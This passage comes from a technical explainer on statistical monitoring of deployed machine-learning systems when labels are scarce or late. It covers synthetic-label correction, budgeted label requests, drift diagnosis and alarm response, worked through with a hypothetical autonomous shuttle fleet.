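If the unflagged finding is genuine, the operator can use it to improve the next round. Suppose the pedestrian came out from behind a parked van, and 30,000 unflagged crossings a week have a van parked beside them. The operator can treat these crossings as a third group and check 500 of them the following week. The estimate for this group should use only the new checks. The operator defined the group because the original crossing was unsafe, so including that crossing would bias the estimate upward.

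Weekly samples of this size also detect change poorly. If the unflagged rate tripled from 1 to 3 in 1,000, the estimated total would rise to about 3,200 on average, but next week's 1,000 checks would have a 20% chance of again finding one unsafe case or none. The operator has to add up the counts over several weeks or get more information from each label.

### Synthetic labels with a correction

*Prediction-powered risk monitoring* (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) combines a few true labels with many *synthetic labels*, which are guesses at the right answer from a second model that can label any input. The monitor computes the deployed model's loss as if the synthetic labels were right, then corrects the result using the few inputs that also have true labels.

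At each step there are $n$ labelled inputs and a larger number $N$ of unlabelled ones. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average true loss on the labelled inputs, $\bar s_L$ the average synthetic loss on the same inputs, and $\bar s_U$ the average synthetic loss on the unlabelled inputs. The estimate of the current risk is

$$\hat R = \bar\ell + \eta\,(\bar s_U - \bar s_L),$$

where the weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. With $\eta = 0$ it uses the true labels alone.

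For the shuttles, the error estimator's flags can serve as synthetic misses. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random crossings and find 26 misses, or 2.6%. The estimator flags 18 of the same 1,000 crossings (1.8%) and 300 of 15,000 others (2.0%). It flags the reviewed crossings slightly less often, so they were probably slightly easier than the rest. Adding the difference in flag rates, with a weight of 0.74, gives an estimated miss rate of 2.6% + 0.74 × 0.2%, or about 2.75%.

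The correction works because the labelled and unlabelled inputs are random draws from the same current data. The synthetic loss therefore has the same expected value in both groups, so the difference between the group averages is zero on average, however inaccurate the synthetic labels are. If the estimator broke and flagged every crossing, the average synthetic loss would be 100% in both groups, the difference would be exactly zero, and the estimate would stay at the reviewers' 2.6%.

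Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, in place of the plain average of the true losses. Because the estimate is right on average, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds, whatever the quality of the synthetic labels. Bad synthetic labels only make the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm. In contrast, the earlier flag-counting method by Amoukou and colleagues requires that false flags do not become more common.

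The guarantee also requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of current data, so an operator cannot use reviews of flagged crossings or reported incidents as the true labels in this formula. The weight for each step may depend only on data from earlier steps, since a weight chosen after seeing the current labels could bias the estimate.

The best weight depends on how closely synthetic and true losses move together:

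$$\eta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

If the synthetic labels are unrelated to the true ones, the covariance is zero, so the best weight is zero and they don't affect the estimate. If their correlation is $\rho$, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by the fraction $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled crossings and $N$ is the number of unlabelled ones. In the previous section, the error estimator flagged 15 of 1,000 crossings, including 12 of the 20 misses, so its correlation with the true labels is 0.69. With 15 unlabelled crossings for each labelled one, the best weight is 0.74 and the variance falls by 44%, so 100 reviewed crossings give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the estimator.

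The true covariance is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. This lets the weight adapt as the synthetic labels get better or worse, but the covariance is hard to estimate when errors are rare. In their experiments each step had one labelled input, so the window held 60 labels. With a miss rate of 2%, about 30% of such windows would contain no misses. The estimated covariance would then be zero, and the monitor would use only the true labels until the next miss.

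### How much the synthetic labels saved

In both main experiments, each step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the allowed probability of ever raising a false alarm was 25%. A safety operator would probably want a stricter limit, which would delay all the alarms.

In the image test, a small neural network classified photographs and a much deeper network supplied the synthetic labels. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the photographs until the running risk exceeded the limit at step 600. The alarm came at around step 760 with their method and around step 800 with the true labels alone. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a variant without the second network, they produced the synthetic losses from the deployed network's own confidence. The alarm then came at about step 760 with their method and about step 790 with the true labels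 alone.

Another experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions. From step 200 the questions were harder, chosen because a different model had failed on them. The running risk exceeded the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without.

The synthetic labels shortened the delay, counted from when the limit was crossed, from 200 steps to 160 for images and from 250 to 220 for the language model. Each step uses one true label, so the synthetic labels saved 30 to 40 true ones. That is useful when a label takes an hour of a doctor's time, but most of the delay remained, partly because the running risk responds slowly.

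The alarm came earlier when the synthetic labels were better. With the weakest of five labelling models and a weight fixed at 1, it came at step 528 on average, hardly earlier than with the true labels alone. The adaptive weight brought this forward to step 509. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labeller, the average was step 461 with the fixed weight and 450 with the adaptive one. In separate runs where the risk stayed within the limit, the share with a false alarm remained below the allowed level throughout.

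An operator who prefers to review suspicious crossings more often can still get an estimate that is right on average, by recording the probability with which each crossing was selected. Cao gives the general form:

$$\tilde L = m(X) + \frac{R}{p(X)}\,\big(L - m(X)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the true loss, $m(X)$ is the predicted loss, $p(X)$ is the probability of requesting a label for that input, and $R$ is 1 if the operator requested it and 0 otherwise. The stratified example is a special case with no prediction, where $p$ is 1 in 10 for flagged crossings and 1 in 990 for the rest. Every input must have some chance of selection, and an error found on an input that had a small chance gets a large weight.

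In Cao's experiments with US census data, requesting labels mainly where errors were expected worked much worse than requesting them at random. The first rule favored cases where an error predictor, trained on Californian records, expected the income model to be wrong, but kept every case's probability of being labeled at or above a tenth of the average. With a budget of 0.5% of the labels, it failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 decisions in all 500 runs for each of three states where the model's error was well above the limit. A rule that chose labels uniformly at random failed in 120 of 500 runs for South Dakota, 102 for West Virginia and 424 for Montana. The predictor underestimated the errors in the new states. The small minimum probability also forced the detector to bet cautiously, so the choice of labels only partly explains the failures.

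### When to request labels

The methods so far collect labels at a steady rate. An operator could instead save most of the budget for periods when something seems to have changed, but would then have to decide what should trigger a request for labels.

Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, proposed a two-stage test. The first stage uses no labels. One version tracks the classifier's uncertainty, and another runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input variable. If this stage detects a possible change, the system requests labels for the data before and after the suspected point. The uncertainty version then trains a new classifier on each side of that point, tests it on the other, and compares the errors with those from randomly shuffled data. If the errors are unusually high, the system accepts the drift as real and retrains.

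The second stage can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a drift that the first stage missed. On seven of eight artificial data sets, the uncertainty version found drifts using 13% to 35% of the labels. The eighth contained real drift that left the input distribution unchanged. Neither version requested any labels on it, and both missed every drift, while the ordinary error-rate detector DDM found them easily. On USENET1, a real data set, the uncertainty version found every drift and the classifier reached 85% accuracy. The input tests found none, and accuracy stayed at 57%, the same as without any updates.

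In *MLDemon*, Ginart and colleagues combined label requests triggered by unusual inputs with periodic requests made regardless of the inputs. They proved that request-and-reverify has no worst-case guarantee, since a harmful change may never trigger a label request. Periodic labels cover that case but also use part of the budget when nothing is wrong.

### The cost of waiting for the next label

In a single-author preprint, Cao asks how much a limited label budget must delay the detection of drift. If an operator reviews every hundredth crossing and the miss rate rises just after a review, the next 99 crossings go unlabeled, so the labels can't reveal the rise before the next review. A rule could instead review crossings in bursts, but to average one label in 100 while the system is safe, it would need longer gaps between bursts.

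Cao proves that this delay is unavoidable for any rule that chooses its requests from past labels alone. If $b$ is the share of decisions labelled while the system is safe, the worst-case delay is, to first order, at least

$$\frac{\ln A}{kl(r,\tau)} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

The first term is the usual detection time with every label available, when the risk has risen to $r$ and the limit is $\tau$. The second is the wait for the first label after the change. The budget applies only while the system is safe, so a rule may label everything once the data suggest that the risk has risen.

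The result requires the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ decisions to be at most $m/A$. A limit on the average time to a false alarm is too weak, as Cao shows with a counterexample. With a budget for labeling 1% of decisions, the rule raises an alarm on the first decision with a probability of 99%. Otherwise it labels every decision and uses a threshold 100 times as strict. It meets the budget on average, and its average time to a false alarm is still at least $A$, but it avoids the added wait only by giving a false alarm at once in most runs. An operator comparing monitors should therefore ask for the probability of a false alarm over a stated period as well as the average time to one.

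The extra wait of $1/b$ is short for a large fleet. At a label rate of 0.2%, it is 500 crossings, which the shuttles together make in about five minutes. A monitor watching one shuttle that makes 1,000 crossings a week would wait half a week.

The rules that Cao tested had much longer delays than this minimum. They reviewed a few decisions in a row and, as soon as the answers looked good, paused for long enough to stay within the budget. If the error rate has just doubled from 7% to 14%, the first decision reviewed after a pause is still correct 86% of the time, so the rule usually pauses again. In simulations of this change, even the fastest of 12 such rules exceeded the delay with full labelling by 33 to 39 times $1/b$. Whether a better rule based on label history can get close to the minimum is an open question.

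### Letting the inputs trigger the labels

Inputs keep arriving between scheduled label requests, so a shift in them can trigger labelling early. Cao's input-triggered rule divides the stream into blocks of several hundred decisions, compares the average inputs in each block with those from a safe period, and requests every label in the next block if the difference is large. On safe data, chance differences trigger just enough requests to use the budget. Only the labels can raise an alarm, so a harmless shift uses some of the labelling budget but does not count as evidence of harm.

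Cao compared this input trigger with label-history rules on the income and commuting models, in states where the models' errors were above the limit. The label-history rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm, even though Cao gave them the exact error rate of the original data and reported the fastest of three designs in each case. The gap grew from about four times at a label rate of 1% to between 12 and 19 times at 0.2%. For the income model in South Dakota at a label rate of 0.5%, the input trigger needed 1,225 decisions on average, compared with 878 when every decision had a label.

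The result was very different when the inputs stayed the same. Cao tested this on Californian inputs with a share of each model's results reversed. This table shows how many of 500 runs raised no alarm within 200,000 decisions:

| Model and label budget | Label history | Input trigger | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 0 | 153 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 0 | 458 | 4 |
| Commuting time (TravelTime), 1% | 0 | 411 | 0 |
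| Commuting time (TravelTime), 0.2% | 2 | 500 | 49 |

In the last row, the input trigger missed the change in every run. It still requested a few labels by chance, but at a rate of 0.2% it would have needed about 1.3 million decisions to collect enough evidence, far more than the test allowed. In a longer test it would have detected some of these changes, but much too late to be useful.

The *hybrid rule* in the last column runs an input trigger and a label-history rule side by side, each with half the budget. It requests a label when either one triggers, and all the labels feed a single alarm. When the inputs shifted, it was within about 3% of the input trigger's speed. When the inputs did not shift, it was slower than a label-history rule with the full budget, by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.2 for the income model, because its label-history part paused about twice as long. That slowdown seems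 acceptable for a safety monitor, since an operator rarely knows in advance whether the next harmful change will show in the inputs.

Harmless shifts are the main practical problem. In Washington, DC, where the income model made fewer errors than in California, the input trigger still requested about 99.8% of the labels. For the commuting model in Alaska, the trigger and the hybrid rule each requested about 99.98%. The budget limits requests only while the inputs look as they did in the safe period, so it did not limit labelling after the shift.

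Cao tried one remedy on the income model. Once enough labels showed that the risk was below the limit, the rule switched its reference to the new inputs and no longer requested every label. Over the whole period after the shift to DC, it used about 2% of the labels and raised no false alarms in 500 runs. Cao did not test the remedy on the commuting model.

For the shuttles, suppose the miss rate rises from 2% to 6% and the limit is 3%. With one false alarm allowed in ten years, the first term of the formula comes to about 1,700 labels. Reviewers who check a random 0.2% of crossings collect that many in six days. If a change in the inputs triggers labelling of every crossing, 1,700 crossings pass within minutes, and the delay comes from the 57 hours of reviewing, which seven people can finish in a day. But the first week of autumn rain could also set off the trigger, and labelling every crossing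 would then take 33,000 hours of work a week, even if the controller handles rain well. The operator therefore needs to cap the extra labels, for instance at 2,000 for each trigger. If the miss rate in those labels is still near 2%, the operator can accept the wet crossings as part of the reference.

Implementation details also affect how a rule handles small increases in the error rate. One of Cao's label-history rules rounded the amounts it added to its score for errors and correct decisions. Because of the rounding, the score started to climb at an error rate of 21.9% instead of about 19.5%, although the limit was 20.1%. When the error rate rose to 21%, the rule mostly went back to pausing, and it missed the change in 472 of 500 runs of a million decisions. A version with more careful rounding and no upper limit on the score missed none, although it needed about 100,000 decisions on average.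 Simulating only large increases would not have revealed the problem.

These results are recent and need independent checking. Cao reports using large language models in developing the proofs. The experiments draw census records independently at random, whereas shuttle crossings on the same rainy evening resemble one another. The analysis also assumes that a requested label arrives immediately, so the reviewers' turnaround time must be added to every delay.

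### Outcomes as rare as one in a million

In all the experiments above, errors occur in at least several decisions out of a hundred. The shuttles' limit for injury collisions is one per million hours, and these methods help very little at that rate.

When unsafe outcomes are very rare, the false-alarm guarantees still hold, but the monitor will almost never raise an alarm of any kind. Synthetic labels no longer help either. If an estimator flagged only 1% of hours but caught 90% of the hours with an injury collision, more than 9,999 in 10,000 of its flags would still be false, and the correlation between flags and collisions would be only about 0.009. Using the flags would then reduce the variance of the estimated collision rate by less than one part in 10,000. To halve the variance, the flags would need to catch most collisions and be right most of the time, and an operator could use an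 estimator that accurate to prevent the collisions.

Stratified sampling still helps somewhat with the flagged hours. With the same estimator and a fleet at its limit, injury collisions occur in about 1 flagged hour in 11,000, so checking some 33,000 flagged hours without finding one would show that the rate there is no higher. The equivalent test for the whole fleet takes 3 million hours. The unflagged hours remain impractical to cover, because showing that they contain fewer than one injury collision per million hours takes 3 million checks, and no estimator can reduce that number without an assumption about what it fails to flag.

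When unsafe events are rare, reviewers' mistakes also far outnumber them. Suppose one hour in a million is unsafe, and a reviewer wrongly marks one safe hour in 1,000 as unsafe. A million reviewed hours will then produce about 1,000 false findings and one real one. This is a serious problem for outcomes that depend on judgement, such as whether a situation could have killed someone, but less so for injury collisions, which are hard to confuse with anything else.

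The operator can still use labels on the steps that lead to a collision, which happen more often than collisions do. For the emergency brake, detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 stops to two takes about 22,000 staged stops, by the same calculation as for severe near misses. If each shuttle makes one test stop a day, this takes about three weeks, compared with 14 months using the collision record. But if the brake fails mostly in low sun, indoor depot tests will show a failure rate far below the real one.

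Random reviews of unflagged crossings are still worth some of the budget, but at these rates they are mainly useful for finding kinds of mistake nobody has thought of. If a new kind of miss affects one unflagged crossing in 1,000, a week's 1,000 random checks have a 63% chance of including at least one example, and four weeks of checks have a 98% chance. The operator can then add this kind of miss to the staged tests long before it causes enough injuries to show in the collision record.

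## Acting on an alarm and correcting the monitor when labels arrive

An alarm means that one signal has crossed its threshold. The cause could be a rainy month, worn tyres, a faulty update or chance, and each needs a different response. Rolling back an update, for example, does not help if the tyres are worn. The operator usually has to respond before any collision labels arrive for the period that triggered the alarm, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from the other signals.

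### Reading several signals together

This table gives the most useful combinations for the shuttle fleet. "Any" means that the signal does not affect the conclusion.

| Inputs | Residuals | Near misses | Estimated error | Sampled labels | Likely cause | Check first | Restrict now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shifted | normal | normal | normal | normal | new but harmless conditions | whether enough labels come from the new conditions | no |
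| shifted | normal | normal | higher | not in yet | unfamiliar conditions, harder or not | a random sample of labels from those conditions | yes, in those conditions |
| any | higher | any | any | any | tyres, brakes, road surface or a sensor | whether one shuttle or the whole fleet is affected | yes, the affected shuttles |
| normal | normal | more | normal | normal | a bad update, or other road users behaving differently | the latest update | yes, roll back |
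| normal | normal | same number, more severe | normal | normal | a bad update or a weaker emergency brake | severity before and after each update, then brake tests | yes |
| any | normal | normal | higher | normal | an outdated error estimator | how many flagged decisions were correct | no |
| normal | normal | normal | normal | worse | real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, or a change in the reviewers | old recordings with known answers | yes |
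| normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | no change, or one that no signal measures | inspections and staged tests | no |

Sampled labels that show a normal error rate can outweigh the other signals only if the sample is large. Suppose the limit on missed pedestrians is 3% of crossings. If reviewers find 4 misses in 200 random crossings, the true rate could still be as high as 4.5%, so the operator cannot dismiss a rise in the estimated error. If they find 40 misses in 2,000 crossings, the observed rate is also 2%, but the true rate could be only as high as 2.6%, which is within the limit.

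Whether to restrict the controller before anyone knows the cause depends on how much harm could happen during the investigation. Suppose one alarm in five is genuine, roughly the share calculated earlier for the error estimator. Suppose also that a harmful update raises the rate of injury collisions from one to ten per million hours. If the alarm is genuine, a week of driving at full speed causes about 0.7 extra injury collisions. Averaged over all alarms, that is 0.14 per week of investigation, which the operator can weigh against a week of slower service. An operator can justify a minor, reversible restriction, such as a lower speed or the previous software version, on much weaker evidence than a fleet-wide stop.

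A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem, and the older version may never have driven in the present conditions. Slowing the shuttles reduces near misses whatever the cause was, so a fall in near misses after a speed restriction does not confirm the diagnosis. The operator can test the suspect version on recorded situations or a closed track while the fleet drives more cautiously.

### Methods that name the type of drift

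Some monitors attach a diagnosis to the alarm. *What Changed?*, a September 2026 preprint by Kentaro Oda, distinguishes three cases:

- For *real* drift, the operator should retrain.
- For *virtual* drift, the operator should reweight the data or recalibrate.
- In the *incomparable* case, old and new inputs hardly overlap, so the operator should collect data before drawing any conclusion.

The method trains two classifiers to predict whether a record comes from the reference window or the recent one. One receives only the inputs, and the other also receives the outcome. If including the outcome improves the predictions, P(Y|X) has changed. The first score measures how well the inputs alone separate the windows, and the second measures how much the outcome adds. Together they cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the inputs alone separate the windows almost perfectly, the outcome can add very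 little, so a low second score is not evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The monitor therefore reports "incomparable" once the input score passes 90% of the maximum. This could happen when the shuttles first encounter snow.

In 40 runs on artificial data, Oda's monitor raised no false alarms, and it detected and correctly diagnosed all 30 changes, typically after 500 to 1,650 records. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. No stream came close to the "incomparable" threshold. Following the diagnosis saved labels when only the inputs had changed. In that case, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while following the diagnosis used none.

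When labels arrived late, Oda's monitor detected real drift later by exactly the label delay, but it detected virtual drift as quickly as before. If the inputs and P(Y|X) change together, the input alarm comes first, and the monitor would report virtual drift until the labels arrive. A shuttle operator should therefore treat a report of virtual drift as provisional until labels from the same weeks arrive.

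Rare outcomes also make changes harder to detect. If the shuttles' miss rate rises from 2% to 6% on unchanged inputs, the second score is only about 0.005. Oda measured scores between 0.13 and 0.24 on a benchmark of insect-sensor recordings with known changes. A monitor would need far more labels to distinguish 0.005 from zero than to distinguish those larger scores from zero.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its diagnosis on bets like those described earlier for testing a model of the vehicle. For each labelled decision, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of reference errors at least as large as the new one. If only 3% of reference errors were as large as the latest error in a shuttle's distance estimate, the p-value is 0.03. As long as nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies the monitor's wealth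 by 1.5 − p, which is 1.47 for this error and 0.7 for an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.8. If the monitor raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Since each bet multiplies wealth by at most 1.5, an alarm takes at least a dozen labels, however large the errors.

A separate set of bets uses only the inputs. When these bets indicate a shift, the monitor reweights the reference errors to match the new inputs, as in the earlier calculation for wet roads. If the p-values then spread evenly again, the monitor raises no alarm. If it raises an alarm despite the reweighting, the diagnosis is an input shift too extreme for the reference data to represent. An alarm without any input shift indicates a change in P(Y|X).

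The corrected 2026 version adds an assumption missing from the first four versions. The false-alarm guarantee requires the p-values to be independent, and Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations. The theorem now requires that each new observation depend only on which values occurred before it, not on their order. The covariate-shift setting they test meets this condition, so the experimental results stand.

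On data sets of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, *WATCH* detected a change in P(Y|X) after 116 to 190 observations on average. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test needed 537 to 803. In a medical-spending test with a harmless shift, an unweighted version of the *WATCH* method raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not.

In Oda's tests, his own re-implementation of *WATCH* detected abrupt changes in 34 to 51 samples, much faster than his method. It also missed three of five gradual or weaker changes in another artificial stream, and raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried. Because Oda was testing a competitor's method, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

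Both diagnoses can miss an unsafe rise in risk. When the shuttles' wet hours rise to 20%, the risk exceeds the limit even though P(Y|X) has not changed. *WATCH* is designed to adapt to such a shift without an alarm, and Oda's policy keeps the deployed model. The diagnosis can guide the repair, but the operator still has to calculate the risk separately.

Coinciding changes can also cause *WATCH* to give the wrong diagnosis. If a bad update arrives in the first week of autumn rain, both sets of bets grow and the rule attributes the alarm to the weather. Oda's monitor reports real drift whenever its second score is high enough, so it could identify the bad update once labels arrive.

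### How much the present evidence supports

While labels are outstanding, the operator still has to decide whether the available evidence justifies letting the controller run. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, an April preprint, proposes a score for this:

$$S = A\,(0.2\,C + 0.3\,F + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,P).$$

Completeness $C$ is the share of decisions with a confirmed outcome. Freshness $F$ is $e^{-0.02d}$ for labels $d$ days old, so it halves about every 35 days. Reliability $R$ measures how well the model performs, and representativeness $P$ measures how closely current data resemble the reference data. The gate $A$ is 1 when completeness and reliability both exceed their set minimums and shrinks when either falls short, so fresh data cannot make up for missing outcomes. Solozobov treats scores below 0.5 as insufficient.

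The test used 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. With simulated label delays and no added drift, the score was 0.52 after 30 days and 0.41 after 60, so the evidence became insufficient just because it aged. Solozobov then added noise to the inputs, relabelled some transactions, or did both. An estimate based on unlabelled data fell clearly below its no-drift value in all ten windows with altered inputs, but did not change at all when only the labels changed. After 150 days the estimate was 0.29, while the score computed with true labels had fallen to 0.008.

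These numbers depend heavily on Solozobov's settings. The fraud model was deliberately simple and performed poorly, so Solozobov had to lower the reliability minimum from the standard 0.7 to 0.15 to keep the gate from closing at once. The weights are judgements, and nothing links a score of 0.5 to any particular rate of harm. Solozobov also counted detections by comparing the altered data with an unaltered copy, which operators do not have.

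A companion preprint from the same month, Solozobov (2026), *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, applies similar monitors to 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. A model trained on 2008 loans stayed in use for the whole period. The monitors' combined score rose from 0.58 in 2009 to its maximum of 1 in 2012 and stayed there, with or without added drift. From then on, an operator who based escalation on that score could not have seen further deterioration. Only the underlying measurements still distinguished added input drift from natural drift. Flipping up to a quarter of the labels again left every monitor unchanged.

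A single score also hides which claim the evidence supports. The shuttle operator could write out the claims one by one. These are invented figures for one week in October:

| Quantity | Latest evidence | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Controller versions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collisions | 3 in 3 million hours, ending twelve weeks ago | above 2.6 per million hours | an average of 39 retired versions |
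| Missed pedestrians | 40 in 2,000 random crossings | above 2.6% | last week's |
| Emergency-brake failures | none in 3,000 test stops | above 1 in 1,000 | any, since updates do not alter the brake |

This table supports the conclusion that last week's version detected pedestrians about as well as before and that the backup brake works. It isn't enough to conclude that the present version meets the limit of one injury collision per million hours. When a controller changes weekly, the number of versions since the last label is more informative than the number of days.

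### Choosing a response within a budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that chooses its response to drift automatically. It labels a random sample of recent decisions and computes an upper confidence bound $U$, called a risk certificate, on their error rate. If $U$ is within a set limit, the system keeps running and may make minor corrections. If $U$ exceeds the limit, the system withholds its answers or hands decisions to a person, then schedules a rollback or retraining.

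Drift2Act restricts the shuttles when an upper bound on the miss rate exceeds the limit, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule raises an alarm only when a *lower* bound does. With 4 misses in 200 crossings, the upper bound is 4.5%. Drift2Act would restrict the shuttles even if nothing had changed, because so small a sample cannot show that they are safe, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule would let them run. Drift2Act is the safer design if the operator can get enough labels, but with too few it would restrict the fleet almost permanently.

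Unlabelled signals help choose among the lower-cost corrections. Drift2Act uses changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty, and any labels that have arrived, to estimate the probabilities of an input shift, a change in P(Y|X) and a shift that affects only one subgroup. It then looks up the expected benefit of each action for each type of shift in a table and picks the action with the best balance of benefit and cost. Recalibration costs 0.2 units, a handover 0.3, adapting the model to unlabelled data 1, a rollback 1.5 and retraining 12. A label costs 0.05, so one retraining costs as much as 240 labels. Waiting periods prevent repeated rollbacks and retraining.

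Lamaakal and colleagues tested it on a stream of tissue slides from different hospitals, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late:

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
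| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The certificate removed all seven violations for about 6 more cost units. The totals depend on the assigned costs, so a company with expensive rollbacks could get a different ranking. The certificate limits only average error. On a second stream, of pictures in different styles, Drift2Act had only one violation, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 61%. A shuttle operator would want a separate certificate for crossings at night, and each certificate needs its own labels.

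A vehicle's fallback has to be an action, such as slowing down or stopping at the kerb, because a vehicle cannot simply withhold an answer. Stopping in traffic has risks of its own. Injury collisions are too rare to certify weekly, so a weekly certificate has to cover missed pedestrians or brake failures instead.

### Correcting the monitor with late labels

The operator can learn from late labels only if, at the time of each decision, it stored the controller version, the inputs, the chosen action, the estimated error, the closest approach, and the probability that the decision would be selected for review. When a label arrives, it should be counted in the week of the decision. If the operator counted a collision from early July against the version running in late September, when the report came in, it would investigate the wrong version. The detector in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift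 Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) does this matching by scoring each late batch of labels against the inputs it belongs to.

Reports for recent weeks are still incomplete. Solozobov describes a common correction that estimates the final count from how quickly reports usually arrive. If 60% of injury reports normally arrive within a month and the operator has three for August at the end of September, it should expect about five in total. The correction fails if people start reporting faster or slower, or if the reports that arrive early differ from the rest.

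Next, the operator can re-estimate the ratio of accidents to near misses. Suppose the past year had eight injury collisions and 4,000 near misses, and the monitor had assumed a ratio of one in 1,000. The new estimate is one in 500, but its 95% interval runs from one in 1,160 to one in 250, so the old ratio remains possible. The operator should report the interval and pool several years of data, with separate counts for pedestrians and vehicles where there are enough events. It should also adopt a higher ratio sooner than a lower one, because underestimating the ratio means underestimating the risk.

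Accepting a harmless shift usually means moving the reference window so that the same shift does not keep triggering alarms. Oda resets the reference after each alarm. A moving reference can hide slow deterioration, so the operator should also keep a fixed reference from the approved version.

To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over any number of restarts, Oda suggests giving the $r$-th monitoring period a share of that 5% proportional to $1/r^2$. The first period gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so the monitor needs stronger evidence, and more time, after every restart. An operator who expects to restart often may prefer to limit false alarms per year instead.

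Late labels also reveal harmful periods in which no alarm sounded. If the labels identify five harmful periods over some years and the error estimator raised an alarm in two of them, its estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 85%. Five periods are too few to judge the estimator, but the operator can add faults deliberately to get more test cases, for instance by replaying old recordings with the distance sensor's readings increased by 10%.

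The same record can help select data for retraining. Xu and Klabjan start saving data when a signal enters a warning zone, which starts two standard deviations above the signal's best level, and retrain on that data if the signal passes three standard deviations. For the shuttles, the operator should add older recordings of rare dangers, since a few weeks of warning-zone data may not contain any.

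### Two cases, month by month

In March, the operator moves 200 of the 1,000 shuttles to a district with tram lines, where driving is no more dangerous than elsewhere. In September, an update makes the shuttles brake slightly later when another vehicle turns across their path. About 83 of these encounters a month come within 1.5 seconds of a collision both before and after the update, but the shuttles now get closer before they react. The scale in the severity model used earlier rises by 20%.

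| Signal | New district, from March | Later braking, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Input test | alarm within days | no alarm |
| Disagreement with the approved controller | no change | rises on the first day |
| Residuals | no change | no change |
| Near-miss count | no change | no change |
| Near-miss severity | no change | detectable by about October |
| Estimated error | rises within days | no change |
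| Sampled labels on pedestrians | normal by mid-March | normal |
| Collision record | uninformative in June | first contact likely after about six months |

**March to June.** The error estimator flags 25 crossings per 1,000 in the new district, up from the usual 15, because tram stops are unfamiliar. The operator slows the shuttles there and has reviewers check 2,000 random crossings from the district. They find 38 misses, or 1.9%, with an upper bound of 2.5%. The upper bound is within the limit, so the operator lifts the restriction in the second week. Only 24 of the 50 flagged crossings in the sample are misses. False flags have therefore risen from 3 to 13 per 1,000, which violates the assumption behind the estimator's alarm.

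In April the operator recalibrates the estimator with the new recordings and adds the district to the moving reference. The input alarm for the district stops, while comparison with the fixed reference still shows the shift. At the end of May, minor contacts are still at about two a week. The injury labels for March arrive in June and show no collisions. A month without collisions has a 72% chance for a fleet at its limit and a 51% chance for a fleet at twice the limit, so the labels add very little evidence that the fleet is within its limit. The operator records the shift as harmless. Responding to it took 67 hours of reviewing and two weeks of slower service.

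**September to December.** The new version disagrees with the approved one from its first day, but only when vehicles turn across its path, and the disagreement could equally reflect an improvement. The vehicle stops exactly as its commands predict, so the residuals stay normal. The reviewers check whether the shuttles notice pedestrians, which the update did not affect. Only the severity of the near misses worsens:

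| Encounters with turning vehicles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than 1.5 s, per month | 83 | 83 |
| Closer than 1.0 s, per month | 15 | 21 |
| Closer than 0.5 s, per month | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Contacts, per year | 0.06 | 1.9 |

The average closest approach falls from 1.21 to 1.15 seconds. If the test allows a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator has a 44% chance of detecting this drop after one month and 73% after two. In this example the alarm comes at the end of October. By then the fleet has received eight further updates, all with the same late braking. The operator cannot tell from the severity data which update caused the drop, because each version had only about 19 encounters. But the disagreement log shows the week in which the braking changed, so the operator rolls back to the last version before that change.

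The late braking had about a 27% chance of causing a collision in those two months. An operator who counted near misses would have waited about half a year, on average, for the first collision. The labels for September arrive in December and probably contain no collision from such an encounter. Zero collisions in 83 near misses rules out only collision-to-near-miss ratios above about one in 28, so the operator should not reinstate the update on that basis. The operator instead records that the severity test detected drift that the near-miss count missed.

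### Current practice and requirements

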